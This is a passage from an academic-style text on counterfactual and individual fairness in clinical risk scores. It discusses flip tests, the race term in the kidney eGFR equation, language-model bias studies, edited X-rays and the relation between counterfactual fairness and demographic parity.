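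Researchers must also decide whom to compare. Two résumés that differ only in the applicant's name may describe a typical white applicant and a very unusual Black one. An auditor may still want to compare them, believing that Black and white graduates of the same school deserve the same chances. A hospital has to make a similar judgment. It could compare the woman with a white patient who has the same poor insurance, or with one who has the insurance that white patients typically have. Only the first comparison treats insurance as a legitimate reason to treat patients differently.

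Mossé and colleagues also separate two questions that the phrase "because of her race" can cover. Their example is Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. One can ask whether she could have watched it if she had been an adult, or whether she could have watched it as a child if society had different rules about childhood. For the heart patient, the first question is what her score would have been had she been white, and the second is what it would have been had being Black brought no disadvantage in housing or medical care. Counterfactual fairness concerns the first question, while the second involves imagining a different society without changing her race, much as VanderWeele and Robinson do when they consider equalizing childhood poverty.

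The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann wrote in 2024 that they do not consider empirical tests of discrimination impossible or misguided. They want researchers to state what they take race to be and what they consider fair treatment in light of it. An alignment is a precise way to state what one takes race to be. The abstraction framework refutes the claim that no causal model could represent race if race is socially constructed, but it does not show that any existing clinical model represents race correctly.

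### A single decision and a whole medical history

If the question is whether a doctor in the emergency department would have ordered a heart test for a white patient with the same complaint, changing the patient's perceived race or the signals of it is enough to answer it. This change happens at a specific time, everything before it can stay the same, and researchers can make it using fictitious patients. Kusner and colleagues have this kind of experiment in mind when they defend race as a cause. Such experiments do not justify the much larger change in their law school example, where race influences grades and test scores that students earned over many years.

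If a score uses a patient's whole medical history, the hypothetical change of race must happen early enough to affect every entry that race has influenced. Sen and Wasow's bundle meets this requirement only if all the relevant elements change together from early in life, which makes it an informal version of the model that Mossé and colleagues propose. VanderWeele and Robinson's stronger reading, in which appearance, parents, genes and culture change together, also starts early enough. Both outline the right kind of change, but a hospital would have to specify the details itself, and no experiment could confirm the result.

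An earlier change covers more of the record but makes the answer less definite, because fewer facts about the patient would certainly have stayed the same. A hospital could choose a point in between. It might define the change as every clinician in its own system perceiving the woman as white from 2016 on, and treat whatever happened before then as background. That counterfactual has a clear meaning, and the hospital could use experiments on clinicians' decisions to inform some of the equations. But a diabetes diagnosis from 2012 would count as unaffected by her race, so a score could use it freely even if she developed the disease because of where she had to live.

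### Sex and age

Sex has a more definite starting point than race. Whether a sperm carries an X or a Y chromosome is close to a matter of chance, so one can imagine the same parents having a boy instead of a girl without changing anything that came before. The later effects are harder to specify. A woman who had pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy, has a higher risk of heart disease later in life. If she had been a man, her record could not have contained that diagnosis, so a modeller would need to know what weakness it revealed and how the same weakness would have appeared in a man. Some differences between the sexes should also affect a prediction. For example, only people with a prostate can get prostate cancer.

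The argument from social construction also applies to sex. In 2020, the United States Supreme Court ruled on a case in which an employer had fired a gay man. The majority held that this was sex discrimination because the employer would not have fired a woman who was attracted to men. The dissenting judges compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Both sides imagined the man as a woman, but they disagreed about what else had to change. A hospital faces the same choice when it asks how a gay man's record would have looked if he had been a woman, and its choice affects which infections doctors would have screened for.

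Everyone who is 58 was once 40, so changing a patient's age does not turn her into somebody else. The change is still ambiguous, because the woman at 40 could be the same woman eighteen years ago, with the medicine of that time, or a woman born eighteen years later, with today's medicine and a different childhood. Either way, much of her record would disappear. Ageing itself also damages the heart, so a score that did not depend on age at all would be of little use to a cardiologist.

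The social effects of age are sometimes easier to specify than those of race, because written rules set some of them. For example, most Americans become eligible for Medicare, the public health insurance programme, at 65. A modeller who changes a patient's age from 64 to 66 therefore knows that the patient's insurance may change too, and can look up how.

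## Clinical tests that change only the recorded race

In many clinical studies, researchers change only the race field in a model's input and check whether the prediction changes, without addressing what a change of race would involve. This procedure, called attribute flipping, needs no causal graph or structural equations, yet several studies present it as a test of counterfactual fairness.

### What a flip holds fixed

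Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, write the flip test as a formula. They took the records of 190 emergency patients, gave each patient twelve combinations of race and sex, and required that a language model assign the same urgency every time:

$$f(x_{clin}, d_i) = f(x_{clin}, d_j)$$

Here $x_{clin}$ is the clinical information, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are two demographic profiles. Because $x_{clin}$ is the same on both sides, the test assumes that the patient would have arrived with the same complaint, vital signs and pain rating had their race been different. The 2017 definition would replace $x_{clin}$ on one side with the clinical information the patient would have had in that case.

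A model that never receives race passes the flip test automatically, since editing a field that the model does not read cannot change its output. It passes even if every other input is a consequence of race. The man with diabetes from the clinic example made five visits a year and would have made eight had he been white. The two scores for him come out as follows:

| Score | As he is | With only the race field changed | Had he been white |
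|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05X$ | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| $0.05X + 0.15A - 0.10$ | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The flip test passes the first score, which is unfair to him by the 2017 definition, and fails the second, which is fair.

Alvarez and Ruggieri (2023), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, use two terms for this difference. A *ceteris paribus* comparison changes one thing and keeps all else equal, while a *mutatis mutandis* comparison also changes whatever depends on it. In their example, a bank's classifier uses salary and account balance but not sex, and it rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and a balance of 7,048. The *ceteris paribus* comparison compares her with men who have similar figures. The *mutatis mutandis* comparison uses men with a salary of about 50,796 and a balance of about 13,852, which are the figures she would have had as a man according to a causal model.

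Alvarez and Ruggieri class counterfactual fairness as *mutatis mutandis* (with the necessary changes made) and the résumé experiments as *ceteris paribus* (all else equal). *Mutatis Mutandis* (2024) describes the all-else-equal comparison as the standard one in discrimination testing, so clinical researchers who change only the recorded race are following an established practice. The *mutatis mutandis* comparison requires more, because experts must agree on a causal model with no hidden common causes. Alvarez and Ruggieri call the assumption of no hidden common causes "particularly deceitful" because it is so hard to test.

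Changing only the recorded race measures only how much the model relies on the race field itself. The result matches the 2017 definition of counterfactual fairness if race affects none of the model's other inputs.

### The kidney equation

Laboratories estimate how well the kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that the kidneys filter out of the blood. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size. A research collaboration called CKD-EPI published a widely used equation in 2009. For a woman with a creatinine level $C$ above 0.7 milligrams per decilitre, it reads

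$$\text{eGFR} = 141 \times \left(\frac{C}{0.7}\right)^{-1.209} \times 0.993^{\text{age}} \times 1.018 \times 1.159^{A}$$

where $A$ is 1 if her record lists her as Black and 0 otherwise. In 2021 the collaboration published a new equation without the race term:

$$\text{eGFR} = 142 \times \left(\frac{C}{0.7}\right)^{-1.200} \times 0.9938^{\text{age}} \times 1.012$$

Suppose the 58-year-old woman with heart failure has a creatinine level of 1.1. The 2009 equation gives her an eGFR of 64, but changing her recorded race from Black to white lowers it to 55. Doctors diagnose chronic kidney disease if the rate stays below 60 for three months, so the race field could determine whether she gets the diagnosis. The same change lowers the estimate by 14% for every Black patient. The 2021 equation gives her 58 whatever race is recorded, so a flip test shows no difference.

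That result does not show that creatinine is unaffected by race. Its level depends on muscle, diet and some drugs as well as the kidneys. The 2009 equation had a race term because Black participants in the underlying studies had higher average creatinine than other participants with the same measured filtration rate.

Suppose the woman's creatinine would have been 1.0 had she been white. The 2021 equation would then have given her 65 instead of 58, so it is not counterfactually fair to her. Her creatinine might have been lower because doctors would have treated her blood pressure earlier, leaving her kidneys healthier. In that case the seven-point gap reflects real damage, and removing it would hide her illness. Alternatively, her kidneys might have been the same and only her diet different, in which case the gap is measurement error.

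The 2009 equation gives her 64 as she is and would have given her 62 as a white woman with a creatinine of 1.0. On these invented figures it is close to counterfactually fair, even though changing only her recorded race moves the estimate by nine points. If her kidneys really are damaged, that near-equality means overlooking the damage. A direct measurement of her filtration rate would show which estimate is closer to the truth, but not what her creatinine would have been if she had been white.

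### Waiting times in an emergency department

Wang, Sambamoorthi and colleagues (2025) applied a flip test to hospital data in *Evaluating fairness of machine learning prediction of prolonged wait times*. They studied 173,856 visits to one urban emergency department from 2019 to 2021 and trained a model to predict which patients would wait at least 30 minutes for an examination room. Waits were that long in 54% of visits by Hispanic patients, 47% by Black patients and 44% by white patients.

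The study cites the 2017 definition and tests the model by changing the recorded race of Black and Hispanic patients to white, "keeping all other features unchanged". Accuracy was 0.75 before and after the change. The false negative rate, the share of long waits that the model failed to predict, stayed at 0.21.

The unchanged features included language, insurance, chronic illness, means of arrival and whether the patient had a primary care doctor. A Spanish-speaking Hispanic patient therefore became a Spanish-speaking white patient. Waits were long in 56% of visits by Spanish speakers and 47% of visits by English speakers, so a model can learn much of the ethnic difference from language alone, and changing the recorded race does not alter language's effect on the prediction.

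Even as a flip test, comparing accuracy is too coarse, because a group's accuracy would not change if changing the recorded race corrected as many predictions as it made wrong. Wang and colleagues also compared the altered predictions with patients' actual waits, but a patient might have waited a different length of time if they had been of another race.

The figures suggest that the race field adds little to the model's overall performance once it has the other inputs, but they do not explain why its error rates differ between groups. The model missed 15% of long waits among Hispanic patients and 24% among Black and white patients. Among patients who were seen promptly, it gave false warnings for 38% of Hispanic patients and 25% of white patients.

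Wang and colleagues included only patients whom a triage nurse had assigned to the middle of five urgency levels. They acknowledge that nurses may be biased against people who visit often. If nurses also rate equally ill patients differently by race, patients of different races in the middle level are not comparable, and changing the race field cannot reveal this.

### Language models and invented patients

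Researchers who test language models often write the cases themselves, so the text does not reflect any earlier doctor's decisions. This makes the experiments similar to the résumé studies, which change only what a reader perceives.

*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 models in 24 configurations, which differed in features such as whether the model reasoned before answering. Every configuration assessed six cases of acute pain, and 17 of the configurations also assessed 50 cases from Q-Pain, an older collection designed by a clinician. Each case had versions for four races and two sexes. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, and others conveyed them through a name, such as Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to recommend an opioid.

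The 58,080 responses yielded 1,386 comparisons with a white man who had the same symptoms. Young and Matthews found 25 with a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after they corrected for all the comparisons in the study. Six remained significant under a weaker correction within each configuration, and in all six the Black patient received a higher pain rating or more opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, no difference in the pain rating exceeded 0.17 points.

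The evidence on opioids is less precise. For 9 of the 238 Q-Pain comparisons, Young and Matthews could not rule out a difference of more than ten percentage points in how often a model offered the drug. Nine of the 17 configurations offered the white man an opioid at least 95% of the time, so other patients could hardly be offered one more often. The choice of model mattered far more than the patient's identity. One model gave the white man the high dose in 6% of its responses, while another did so in 93%.

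The fixed part of a vignette can decide the outcome of a flip test. In Young and Matthews's pilot study, the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and two of the four models returned exactly that number every time. Young and Matthews removed the rating because a copied number cannot reveal a disparity. But a model used in a hospital would usually receive a pain rating. If a nurse recorded 6 for a Black patient and would have recorded 8 for a white patient in the same pain, a model that copied the number would pass every flip test and still reproduce the disparity in its output.

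Language models also change their answers when the patient's details stay the same. Young and Matthews repeated identical prompts and found that changing the patient's identity altered the answer more often than repetition did, but only by a median of half a percentage point. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) used rewording as the baseline. On 919 medical exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when the patient's gender was swapped and 14.1% when a sentence was only paraphrased.

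Yang and colleagues argue that every edit to a text changes its wording along with the attribute, so a raw count of changed answers is weak evidence of an effect of race or sex. When they reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant against their new baseline. Counting changed answers can also miss a real bias, because a model's probability for an answer may shift without the answer changing. They therefore recommend comparing the probabilities, and they detected a gender bias this way in a test on occupations.

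The reassuring result on pain does not extend to every clinical task. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 1,152 vignettes to ten configurations of language models. In clear cases of anorexia, the models almost always diagnosed anorexia. In ambiguous cases, the odds of a diagnosis of major depression were 6.09 times as high for Black patients as for white patients with the same symptoms. If a white patient had a 20% chance of that diagnosis, a Black patient would have about a 60% chance. Random variation between answers would not produce such a large difference in one direction.

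McCalla and colleagues say that their design "operationalizes counterfactual fairness", and that researchers can test directly on language models what they cannot observe in human patients. The design directly tests how a model responds when the label changes and the text stays the same. The 2017 definition also depends on how the text would have differed if the patient's race had been different. An invented patient has no past that could have gone differently, so there is no answer to that question unless the researchers supply one. Their result is still a serious warning about using such models for ambiguous cases, because the models relied on the label when the symptoms were inconclusive.

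### Edited X-rays

A chest X-ray has no race field to change, but computer models can often predict a patient's race from the image. Ma, Quinzan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging*, therefore trained a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise, to redraw an X-ray as if the patient were of another race. They used two large X-ray collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, and included only patients who reported their race as Asian, Black or white.

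Their criterion holds all other features of the image, $Z$, constant:

$$E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a), Z = z] = E[\hat{Y} \mid do(A = a'), Z = z]$$

They describe this as close to counterfactual fairness, but it is a *ceteris paribus* comparison. If unequal treatment of high blood pressure has enlarged a Black patient's heart, the enlarged heart belongs to $Z$ and stays in the edited image.

For each collection, Ma and colleagues tested 100 classifiers, ten versions of each of ten diagnostic models. They compared the results with a measure of how often a change of race leaves a classifier's expected output the same. Their test matched this measure more closely than tests based on demographic parity or equality of opportunity. In CheXpert, the two group-based tests rejected almost all the classifiers for an enlarged heart and for consolidation (filling of the air spaces in the lung), although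 these classifiers were largely unaffected by race according to the measure.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Nobody has a list of the features in $Z$ for real X-rays, so the researchers used a neural network to learn them. Their test and their measure of the truth both assume that the learned features capture everything relevant apart from race, an assumption they concede "is not adequately proved".

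The network also learns features that are nearly independent of race. If enlarged hearts are more common among the Black patients in the data, the network has to leave out some information about heart size, because features that fully described it would not be independent of race. The generator may then shrink the heart when it edits a Black patient's image to represent a white patient. A classifier that responded to the smaller heart would appear to be using race when it was using a sign of disease. A radiologist could check whether the heart shrank by measuring it in the original and edited images.

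### What the race field contains

All these tests take the recorded race as given. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* reports that in places without clear standards for collecting race, clerks have filled in the field by looking at the patient, and they use the category "other" too often. The article also cites Klinger and colleagues, who compared health records with patients' own reports. The records correctly listed the race or ethnicity of 70.9% of the patients who called themselves Black and 83.8% of those who called themselves Hispanic. Of the patients who did not call themselves Black, 98.8% were not listed as Black.

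Studies at other hospitals have found smaller and larger discrepancies. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* surveyed 117 patients at an academic medical center and found that the recorded race was wrong for 13% of them. *Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* compared the records of 206 children in an emergency department with what their parents said. The records misidentified 56 (27%), including all 17 whose parents described them as multiracial. Both samples are small. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data*, which covers Florida, reports that error rates differ widely between hospitals and warns against judging one hospital by the state's average.

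The race field can also be blank or uninformative. In the Stanford data, race was unknown for 2.8% of patients, and these patients had an unusually high death rate. Wang and colleagues excluded every visit with no recorded race. If the sickest patients are the least able to answer a clerk's questions, this exclusion removes the people for whom a prediction matters most.

Researchers then merge categories to get groups large enough to analyse. The waiting-time study combined race and ethnicity into a single variable with five values, so a Black Hispanic patient counts only as Hispanic. Changing that patient to "non-Hispanic white" alters both race and ethnicity, so it is impossible to tell from the result which one mattered. A change to "other" is even less clear, because "other" is not a specific group whose circumstances a causal model could describe.

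These errors distort the structural equations. Suppose 1,500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients are Black, and its records are as accurate as those in the comparison by Klinger and colleagues. The records would list about 1,166 patients as Black, 102 of them wrongly, and would miss about 436 Black patients. If Black patients really make three fewer clinic visits a year on average, the recorded groups would differ by only 2.6 visits, even if the errors were unrelated to visits. A developer who relied on the records would underestimate the effect of race by about 14%.

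For a single patient the error can be much larger. If a clerk had listed the man with five clinic visits as white, his counterfactually fair score would have fallen from 0.30 to 0.15, while the simple score that ignores race would have stayed at 0.25. A formula that uses race to remove the effects of race therefore depends on the accuracy of the recorded race, which a clerk may have entered at a glance.

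A causal graph for such data needs one variable for the patient's race and another for the entry in the record. Which variable matters depends on the effect being modeled. A doctor may respond to the patient's appearance or to the recorded race, but a lifetime of housing and schooling doesn't depend on the record. Attribute flipping changes only the entry. This change is well defined, and it happens by accident when a clerk chooses the wrong category. Under the 2009 kidney equation, such a mistake could have lowered the woman's eGFR from 64 to 55, and a flip test measures that difference.

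## How counterfactual fairness relates to individual fairness

The flip test is a special case of individual fairness, which is six years older than counterfactual fairness and requires that similar people get similar predictions. Individual fairness needs no causal model, so it might appeal to a hospital that cannot justify its structural equations. But it needs a measure of how similar two patients are, and its relation to counterfactual fairness depends on that measure.

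### The Lipschitz condition

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, consider a rule $f$ that gives each person a probability for every possible decision. The rule is individually fair if, for any two people $x$ and $y$,

$$D(f(x), f(y)) \leq d(x, y)$$

Here $x$ and $y$ stand for everything known about each person, including race. The distance between the two people is $d$, and the distance between the ways the rule treats them is $D$. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast the output can change as the input changes.

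One choice for $D$ is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible decisions. If one patient has a 30% chance of a nurse visit and another has a 45% chance, the probabilities of a visit differ by 0.15, as do the probabilities of no visit, so $D$ is 0.15. The rule is fair to this pair only if $d$ is at least 0.15.

The metric $d$ is never negative, is symmetric, and is zero between a person and themselves. It depends on the task, because two patients may be alike for predicting readmission but not for prescribing a drug. Dwork and colleagues want it to reflect who is truly alike or, failing that, society's best approximation. They think it should be public and open to revision, and they imagine a regulator imposing it or a civil rights organization proposing it. A rule that treats everyone identically satisfies the condition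 under any metric, so they look for the rule with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy it.

The condition conflicts with sharp cutoffs. If a hospital sends a nurse to every patient who scores 30% or more, patients at 29.9% and 30.1% get opposite decisions and $D$ is 1. Unless the two patients are completely different under $d$, the hospital would have to assign visits partly at random to meet the condition. For instance, it could raise the chance of a visit steadily from zero at a score of 25% to 100% at a score of 35%. The woman with heart failure, who scored 27%, would then have a 20% chance of a visit. Counterfactual fairness doesn't conflict with sharp cutoffs, because if a score has the same distribution in both worlds, so does any decision that depends only on the score.

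### Counterfactual versions as similar patients

Individual fairness leaves the choice of similarity metric open. Kusner and colleagues see this as both a strength and a weakness, because the definition is general but offers no unified way to define similarity. They suggest that if a prediction depends only on a set of variables $W$, two people can be considered alike when they have the same $W$. If race causes none of the variables in $W$, treating such people equally is also counterfactually fair. On this view, counterfactual fairness is a form of individual fairness in which a causal model determines who is alike.

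Loftus and colleagues connect individual and counterfactual fairness through matching, a statistical method for estimating what would have happened to someone under a different treatment. The researcher finds someone who received the other treatment and is close to the original person in variables that the treatment does not affect, then uses the match's outcome to estimate the original person's counterfactual outcome. If $d$ measures this closeness, individual fairness resembles counterfactual fairness with real people in place of counterfactual ones. One difference is that individual fairness applies to every pair of people, while matching uses only the closest pairs.

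Matching works poorly for race because few entries in a health record are unaffected by it. Loftus and colleagues raise a related problem with individual fairness, that so many variables vary with race or sex that it is hard to find a distance that does not permit some discrimination.

*Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes a compromise called individual direct discrimination, which compares one person's treatment with that of similar people in each group. The similarity measure uses only the direct causes of the outcome, excluding the sensitive attribute, and accounts for how strongly each one affects the outcome. An auditor needs a causal graph and estimates of those effects, but does not have to work out any individual's counterfactual outcome.

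### When one standard implies the other

The relation is easiest to prove when a patient's record and race determine the background variables $U$ exactly, as in the simplest clinic example. Each patient $i$ then has one counterfactual version $i'$ with the same $U$ but the other race, and counterfactual fairness requires $f(i) = f(i')$.

Suppose the metric puts zero distance between every patient and their counterfactual version. Individual fairness then gives

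$$D(f(i), f(i')) \leq d(i, i') = 0$$

Since $D$ cannot be negative, it must be zero. Two distributions with a total variation distance of zero are identical, so $f(i) = f(i')$. Individual fairness with this metric therefore implies counterfactual fairness.

The proof needs the condition to hold for every possible patient, because $i'$ is usually not a real person. Dwork and colleagues, however, state their condition for real individuals. A hospital could confirm that the condition holds for every pair of patients in its records and still violate counterfactual fairness if none of those patients' counterfactual versions are in the records.

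A score can be counterfactually fair without being individually fair. Take the clinic equation $X = 10 - 3A + U$, and let $X$ be a patient's average number of visits over many years, so that it need not be a whole number. A score of 0.20 for patients with $U$ below zero and 0.40 for everyone else is counterfactually fair, because changing $A$ leaves $U$ unchanged. But patients with a $U$ of −0.1 and 0.1 are almost identical, and their scores differ by 0.20. If the metric is $0.05|u - u'|$, individual fairness allows a difference of only 0.01. Counterfactual fairness compares each patient only with counterfactual versions of the same patient, so it doesn't limit how much the scores of two similar patients may differ.

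When the metric uses only observed features, a score can be individually fair but counterfactually unfair. Let the distance between two patients be $0.05|x - x'|$, where $x$ and $x'$ are their numbers of visits, and let $D$ be the difference between their scores. The score $0.05X$ is then individually fair, because scores differ by exactly as much as the metric allows. But it is counterfactually unfair to the man with five visits, because the metric counts the three visits he lost because of his race as a legitimate difference between him and his counterfactual version.

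The table compares three scores under both metrics.

| Score | Counterfactually fair | Individually fair, distance in visits | Individually fair, distance in $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.05X$ | no | yes | no |
| $0.40 + 0.05U$ | yes | no | yes |
| 0.20 if $U < 0$, otherwise 0.40 | yes | no | no |

The score $0.40 + 0.05U$ violates individual fairness when distance is measured in visits, because it gives 0.30 to the Black man with five visits and 0.15 to a white patient with five visits. Silva defends such differences in reply to Fawkes and colleagues, who had worried that a counterfactually fair predictor would not reflect the achievement of an exceptional law school applicant with a disability. Suppose this applicant has a grade average of 3.0 and would have had 3.6 without the disability. Another applicant has 3.0 without a disability and would have had 2.4 with one. A predictor that averages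 each applicant's two grades gives them 3.3 and 2.7. The higher prediction reflects the first applicant's achievement, whereas individual fairness with distance measured in actual grades would require equal predictions.

### A metric built from a causal model

Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2024), in *Bridging Causality, Individual Fairness, and Adversarial Robustness*, define a causal fair metric as one that meets two requirements. The distance between a person and any of their counterfactual versions must be zero, and a small change in a background variable that does not belong to the sensitive attribute must produce only a small change in distance. The proof above uses the first requirement.

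To calculate such a metric, one drops the sensitive attribute from each record, replaces every other entry with its background variable, and measures the distance between the resulting records. Suppose a record contains the number of clinic visits, $X = 10 - 3A + U_X$, and the blood sugar index from the screening example, $G = U_G + 4A$. The metric is ordinary straight-line distance, with a difference of one visit counted as equal to one point on the index. A Black patient with five visits and an index of 94 has background values $U_X = -2$ and $U_G = 90$.

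| White patient's record | Background values | Distance from the Black patient |
|---|---|---|
| 5 visits, index 94 | −5 and 94 | $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ |
| 8 visits, index 90 | −2 and 90 | 0 |

The white patient with the identical record is five units away, while the one whose record differs in both entries is at distance zero.

The main objection to strict counterfactual fairness also applies to this metric. In the screening example, patients have diabetes if their index is above 92, so the metric assigns zero distance to a Black patient who is ill and a white patient who is not. Few doctors would consider them alike. Dwork and colleagues allow any metric that suits the task, so a clinic could choose one that counts real illness and ignores only the effect of race on visits. But it would then have to decide which effects of race to ignore, as in path-specific fairness.

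A causal fair metric also depends on the structural equations. Ehyaei and colleagues show that neither observations nor experiments are enough to learn the metric without further assumptions about the causal model. For instance, the two models in the coin example fit the same data but give contradictory distances.

An alternative is to train a neural network on pairs of people that someone has labelled with a distance, or simply as close or not close. This avoids writing the equations, but whoever labels the pairs needs much the same knowledge. An expert who says that a Black patient with five visits is close to a white patient with eight is judging how race affects the number of visits.

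### What individual fairness misses without a graph

Plečko and Bareinboim show that the condition can mislead if one ignores causal structure. They imagine two companies that score job applicants, and measure how similar two applicants are by the difference between their aptitude test results. The first company adds a point for applicants of one sex. A hidden factor related to age subtracts a point, and in the data it affects exactly the same applicants. The two effects cancel, so applicants with equal test results get equal scores on average. The company satisfies individual fairness even though sex has a direct effect of one point on the score.

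At the second company, the hidden factor raises the test results of one sex by a point, and the job score depends on how well applicants prepared. Sex has no effect on the score, but applicants of different sexes with the same test result prepared to different degrees. Their average scores therefore differ by a point, which violates individual fairness.

Under the standard fairness model, which rules out hidden common causes of this kind, the condition does have a causal meaning. If the metric ignores the sensitive attribute, two people with identical records must get the same prediction, so the attribute can't affect the prediction directly. It may still affect the prediction through the record, and a flip test doesn't rule this out either.

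The choice of variables in the metric creates a further problem. In another of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company hires accountants based on a test. Women do better than men of the same age, and older applicants do better than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger because they tend to leave the profession earlier. As a result, test results have the same distribution for both sexes. With a metric based only on the test, the company is individually fair and hires equal shares of men and women. Yet sex has an indirect effect of 14 percentage points, which a spurious effect of the same size cancels. Whether that is acceptable may depend on why women leave, which the metric does not capture. A clinic could see the same pattern if its Black patients were sicker than white patients of the same age but younger on average.

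Including every variable in the metric doesn't solve the problem, because any recorded difference between two patients can then justify different treatment. Dwork and colleagues prove that individual fairness guarantees similar average treatment of two groups only if the groups are close to each other under the metric. They describe a lender whose metric splits people into two distant clusters by credit score. In a population of 1,000 with a minority of 100, the low-scoring cluster contains 90 people from the minority and 90 others. The lender has to treat people within each cluster alike, but it can offer the low-scoring cluster much worse terms, which then go to 90% of the minority and 10% of everyone else.

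### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity does restrict such gaps, and a hospital can check it without causal equations. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argue that counterfactual fairness is essentially equivalent to demographic parity. If they are right, counterfactual fairness protects individual patients no more than a comparison of group scores does.

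They first prove that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity, assuming that the background variables are independent of the sensitive attribute. They average both sides of the definition of counterfactual fairness for patients of race $a$ over all those patients' records. The left side becomes the distribution of the patients' actual scores, and the right side becomes the distribution of the scores they would have had as members of race $a'$. Since the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, the right side is also the distribution of actual scores in group $a'$. The two groups therefore have the same distribution of scores.

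Fawkes and colleagues had already proved this, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) derives it for university admissions without confounding. Silva accepts the result under these conditions. If race is independent of the background variables, hospitals can therefore rule out counterfactual fairness when the distribution of scores differs between groups. But race is not independent of them in the town where Black residents go to hospital only when severely ill, so a score can be counterfactually fair there without satisfying parity.

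Rosenblatt and Witter also tested the independence assumption on the law school data. They found no sign that the estimates of latent knowledge differed between groups defined by race and sex (p = 0.95), but the error terms in their version of the additive model did differ, with p-values of 0.013 for earlier grades and about $3 \times 10^{-18}$ for the entrance exam. Silva doubts that their version follows the original method, and points out that a wrong causal model is not an argument against the definition.

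The disagreement is about the reverse claim, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness. Rosenblatt and Witter take any score that satisfies demographic parity, define the score itself as the background variable, and use it as the prediction. This variable is independent of race because the score satisfies parity, and by construction it stays the same when race changes. They acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves, and that Nilforoshan and colleagues had shown the claim to be false when the model is given in advance.

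Silva objects that calling a calculated number a background variable doesn't make it a fact about the patient that would have stayed the same. He gives a counterexample in which a score measures how far each person is from their own group's average:

$$\hat{Y} = \frac{X - \mu_A}{\sigma_A}$$

Here $\mu_A$ and $\sigma_A$ are the average and standard deviation in the person's group. Suppose clinic visits are normally distributed, with an average of ten for white patients and seven for Black patients and a standard deviation of two in both groups. The man with five visits scores −1. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the numbers of visits a patient would make as a Black person and as a white person. If he had been white, his score would have had an average of $-\rho$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$.

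| Correlation $\rho$ | His score had he been white |
|---|---|
| 1 | exactly −1 |
| 0.5 | average −0.5, standard deviation 0.87 |
| 0 | average 0, standard deviation 1 |

The score satisfies demographic parity for every value of $\rho$, but it is counterfactually fair only if $\rho$ is 1. No data can determine $\rho$. In the reversal model of the coin example, $\rho$ is −1.

Demographic parity can lead to a counterfactually fair score under strong enough assumptions. The additive clinic equation sets $\rho$ to 1. If a hospital then adds a multiple of $A$ to the score $0.05X$, demographic parity requires that multiple to be 0.15, which gives the fair score calculated earlier. But this works because the hospital has already accepted the equation. From demographic parity alone, it could not have determined whether the score was fair to the man with five visits.

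### Whether the guarantee is individual

Rosenblatt and Witter noticed that methods they regarded as fair by the same definitions ranked 40 Black men in the law school data very differently. They propose that a fair method should preserve an ordinary predictor's ranking of people within each group. Silva replies that unstable rankings are unsurprising because law school grades are hard to predict, and questions why anyone would want to preserve the ranking of a predictor that may be unfair. For example, a hospital's ranking of Black patients by clinic visits might partly reflect how far each lives from the clinic.

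Silva reports that Plečko and Bareinboim question whether counterfactual fairness is fully individual, because it requires a prediction to have the same distribution in the actual and counterfactual worlds but does not require each person's prediction to have the same value in both. Silva answers that the distinction matters only in useless cases, such as a predictor that uses separate random noise in each world. The distinction disappears for a score that a hospital calculates from the record without randomness, because the patient's actual score is a single value and the counterfactual distribution must consist of that value alone. If even a small share of the patients with a given record would have scored differently as members of another race, the score violates the definition.

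Counterfactual fairness is therefore an individual guarantee, but only if the causal model is right. *Fair Enough?* (2023) explains that the more individual a fairness measure is, the less likely it is to be calculable from observational data alone. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that counterfactual fairness has this problem whenever there are mediators, even if the complete causal graph is known and there are no hidden common causes. Demographic parity is much easier to verify because it is a much weaker guarantee.

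### Deciding which patients are alike

Like counterfactual fairness, individual fairness protects individuals, but it does not require a counterfactual record. Someone still has to specify which patients are alike. Dwork and colleagues point to AALIM, a cardiology decision support project that finds similar patients using heart ultrasound videos, heart sounds, electrocardiograms and doctors' reports. They consider it a possible starting point, although it did not provide the metric their method needs.

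Dwork and colleagues also suggest asking experts for the distances between selected pairs of people and estimating the rest. A hospital with 10,000 patients has about 50 million pairs, so the experts could judge only a tiny fraction. Machine learning can help with distances within a group, but they expect that comparisons across groups, which matter most for racial fairness, may need human insight.

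Using the record itself to measure similarity can build unequal care into the metric. Imagine three patients whose records are otherwise the same:

| Patient | Actual condition | Diagnosis in the record |
|---|---|---|
| White patient | diabetes | diabetes |
| Black patient whose doctor never ordered a test | diabetes | none |
| Healthy patient | no diabetes | none |

Under a metric based on these records, the distance between the untested Black patient and the healthy patient is zero. Individual fairness then requires the hospital to give both patients the same score, but allows it to give the white patient with diabetes a very different one.

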